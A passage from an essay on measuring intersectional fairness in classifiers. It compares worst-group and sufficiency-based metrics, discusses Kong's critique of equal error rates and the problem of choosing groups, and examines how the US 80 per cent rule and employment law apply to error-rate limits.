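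Wang and colleagues mention that social choice theory uses "egalitarian" for the rule that raises the lowest utility as high as possible, which a philosopher would call putting the worst-off first. They suggest that minimizing the largest gap between groups corresponds to this rule if one treats each pair of groups as an individual. The most unequal pair always includes the worst-off group, but its gap also shrinks if the best-off group gets worse, so minimizing the largest gap can still reward levelling down.

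Himmelreich and colleagues favour sufficiency. They ask for the highest performance level *c* that every group reaches, after allowing for uncertainty. For each group with performance *m* and *n* members, they calculate

*m* ± 1.64 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*)

and take the lowest value over the groups. The "optimist" uses the plus sign and presumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise. The "pessimist" uses the minus sign and presumes the opposite. With specificity as *m* and *n* counting only the negatives, the results for the three example classifiers, converted back to FPRs, are:

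| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group FPR | 20% | 22% | 18% |
| Optimist | 17.1% | 19.0% | 15.2% |
| Pessimist | 22.9% | 25.0% | 20.8% |

The classifiers rank C, A, B throughout, as they do on worst-group FPR. The measure expresses sufficiency only when someone sets a pass mark in advance. With a ceiling of 20 per cent, all three classifiers pass for the optimist and none pass for the pessimist. When the measure is used only to rank classifiers, it gives priority to the worst-off group.

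Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that the optimist's version may discourage an office from collecting more data on a group, because fairness is hard to disprove with few cases. When they simulated extra data collection on benchmark datasets, the optimist's score tended to rise, so this incentive did not show up there.

### What equal numbers leave out

Kong rejects the aim of most of these measures, which is to equalize some statistic across groups formed by combining attributes. She argues that intersectionality is about how racism, sexism and other forms of oppression work together, and that lists of attributes miss this. Her example is the face-recognition systems that failed most often on darker-skinned women. She traces the failure to image collections that included few Black women. She attributes that shortage to crowdworkers who may treat white or male faces as typical and to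 companies that employ few Black women as developers. Equalizing error rates would not change these causes.

Kong also denies that equal rates are always fair. In her example, 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy, a field with very few Black women. Admitting a third of each group would let in ten white men and one Black woman, which preserves the imbalance. Kong thinks that fairness may require admitting two of the three Black women, or all of them. Under the original definition of differential fairness, admitting two would raise ε from 0 to 0.69. Admitting all three would make ε infinite, because the programme would reject no Black women.

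Kong calls the removal of measured bias "weak" fairness and the use of algorithms to challenge oppression "strong" fairness. She asks, for instance, whether a recidivism tool should be used to jail people for longer or to keep them away from the poverty, violence and addiction that lead to reoffending. The harm of a false positive depends on the answer. If a high score led to drug treatment or help with housing, the bail tool's 40 per cent would mean that more people in group 2 received help they did not strictly need, and few auditors would see an urgent need to lower it.

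Kong expects some researchers to answer that ending social injustice is not their job. She agrees that it is not theirs alone, and proposes that they work with defendants, social workers, judges and others. Another objection is that her own leading example depends on a table of error rates by subgroup, without which the failure on darker-skinned women would have been much harder to prove. Her argument is strong against anyone who takes a low ε as proof of fairness, but weaker against using ε to decide where to look for unfairness, and she herself calls parity among subgroups a step forward.

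Wang and colleagues raise a more formal version of the worry, which is that a typical fairness measure gives the same value if someone swaps the labels "Black women" and "white men". Group 2 in the bail example could be either, and every value in the tables would stay the same. This is odd for a theory that starts from the history of particular groups.

Their own remedy, the rank correlation with base rates, only partly answers the objection. Because it uses base rates as a proxy for social position, the correlation does not change if the swapped labels carry their base rates with them. A measure that fully answered the objection would need weights for particular groups, and those weights would have to be justified. Himmelreich and colleagues' principle of minimal justice requires only that disadvantaged groups get at least the same weight as others.

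American employment law comes close to requiring the symmetry that Wang and colleagues object to. In *Ames v Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that Title VII, the federal ban on workplace discrimination, gives the same protection to members of majority and minority groups. The Office of Legal Counsel concedes that *Ames* concerned intentional discrimination, but extends its reasoning to disparate impact and argues that a racially one-sided rule would be unconstitutional. Several legal scholars, and the US Commission on Civil Rights in 1981, had argued the opposite, because they saw disparate impact doctrine as a way to help groups that have suffered exclusion. An auditor who weights groups by their history may therefore have a good philosophical case but face a serious legal problem in the United States. The law does not forbid keeping the measure symmetric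 and using history to interpret the result.

### Which groups should count

These measures all presuppose a list of groups, and Kong argues that there is no neutral way to draw one up. If auditors keep adding attributes, 30 two-valued ones produce more than a billion groups, and eventually each person is a group of one. If they stop somewhere, they repeat the arbitrary selection that allowed fairness gerrymandering. Suppose a hiring model learns to prefer Asian men with work visas and degrees from East Coast universities to Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees. Auditors would have to decide whether the second group needs protection or the pattern is a coincidence.

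One way to limit how finely people are divided into groups is to use only the attributes that the law protects. Kong objects that the law often protects attributes late, as it did with sexual orientation and gender identity. Another way is to keep only the groups large enough to measure, but a group may be scarce in the data because of oppression.

The operator of an airport body scanner chooses "male" or "female", and the scanner raises an alarm when a body departs from the chosen type. The design researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary, describes triggering an alarm whichever button the operator presses. An auditor who builds a list of groups from records with only two genders will leave out nonbinary travellers and cannot calculate their false positive rate.

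Himmelreich and colleagues show that even a modest list of attributes produces thousands of groups. For Europe they count three two-valued attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities, which makes 2³ × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups before adding age. With 100 honest people from each, a fraud audit would need 259,200 labelled cases. Their examples of discrimination are more specific: Hungarian Roma in housing, Maghrebi French people in the labour market, and people of African descent in the criminal justice systems of England and Wales. An auditor who starts from such known patterns has fewer groups to test and a reason to test each one.

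*15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a review of the field, favours research on particular groups because such research takes account of their history. An audit of university admissions, for example, should consider why fewer women apply to science departments as well as whether admission rates are equal. The review's other example is software that analyses video interviews, which may work acceptably for both groups being compared but fail for people with speech impairments.

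Starting from known history can miss a new model's failures on people whom nobody has thought of as a group. Wang and colleagues therefore give different advice for training and for auditing. In training, finer groups do not always help. They trained models on census data with Asian and Pacific Islander people as one group, two groups, or more than ten, but always measured the gaps among the finest groups. On a dataset about travel to work, the smallest gap, 3 percentage points, came from a model trained with only two groups. For auditing, they recommend using the finest groups available, with error bars, and collecting more labels if experts think an important attribute is missing.

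It seems better for auditors to use history to decide which groups an audit must include, and then search more widely for others, provided they treat what they find as leads to check on new data. This does not answer Kong's question about the West Coast graduates, because someone still has to judge whether a confirmed gap between two such groups is an injustice or only an inefficiency.

### What the 80 per cent rule can justify

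Fairness papers often take their threshold, ε = 0.2231, from the American 80 per cent rule for selection rates. Applying this threshold to error rates raises several problems.

A selection rate covers all applicants, qualified or not, so the law lets an employer justify a low ratio. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, the employer can do this by showing that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the worker can then point to an alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. An FPR covers only people who should not have been flagged. Even so, the bail table shows that a single accurate rule can produce a twofold difference in FPRs, and a limit on FPRs alone gives a court no opportunity to consider that explanation. This weakens the argument that the limit for error rates should be stricter than 0.8 because no employer needs to make more mistakes about one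 group.

The rule also compares rates of a favourable outcome, so its nearest equivalent here is the ratio of specificities. That ratio is 0.997 for the fraud check, which passes, and 0.75 for the bail tool, which fails. The FPR ratios are 0.25 and 0.50, so both classifiers fail. The 0.8 threshold does not help in choosing between these ratios.

Rare errors also make the limit hard to check. If two groups both have a true FPR of 0.1 per cent, an auditor needs about 154,000 honest people in each group before the margin of error on the log-ratio falls to 0.2231. At an FPR of 20 per cent, the auditor needs only about 620 in each.

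The Office of Legal Counsel's main objection would apply to any numerical limit of this kind. It argues that employers who fear liability for a disparity will make decisions by race to avoid one. Its example is New Haven, which discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam because white candidates had done better, and lost in the Supreme Court in 2009. Debiasing methods that set a separate threshold for each race use race at least as explicitly, so a low ε obtained that way could be evidence of discrimination in a hiring case. Supporters of disparate-impact law can answer that Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and that an employer can also respond to a disparity by finding a better test.

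Title VII covers employment, so the rule never governed a benefits office or a bail court. For public bodies, the opinion cites *Washington v Davis* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that a neutral law does not violate the Constitution only because it affects one race more than another. A benefits office or court that adopts 0.2231 as its limit is making a policy choice and has to justify it by the harm a wrong flag does.
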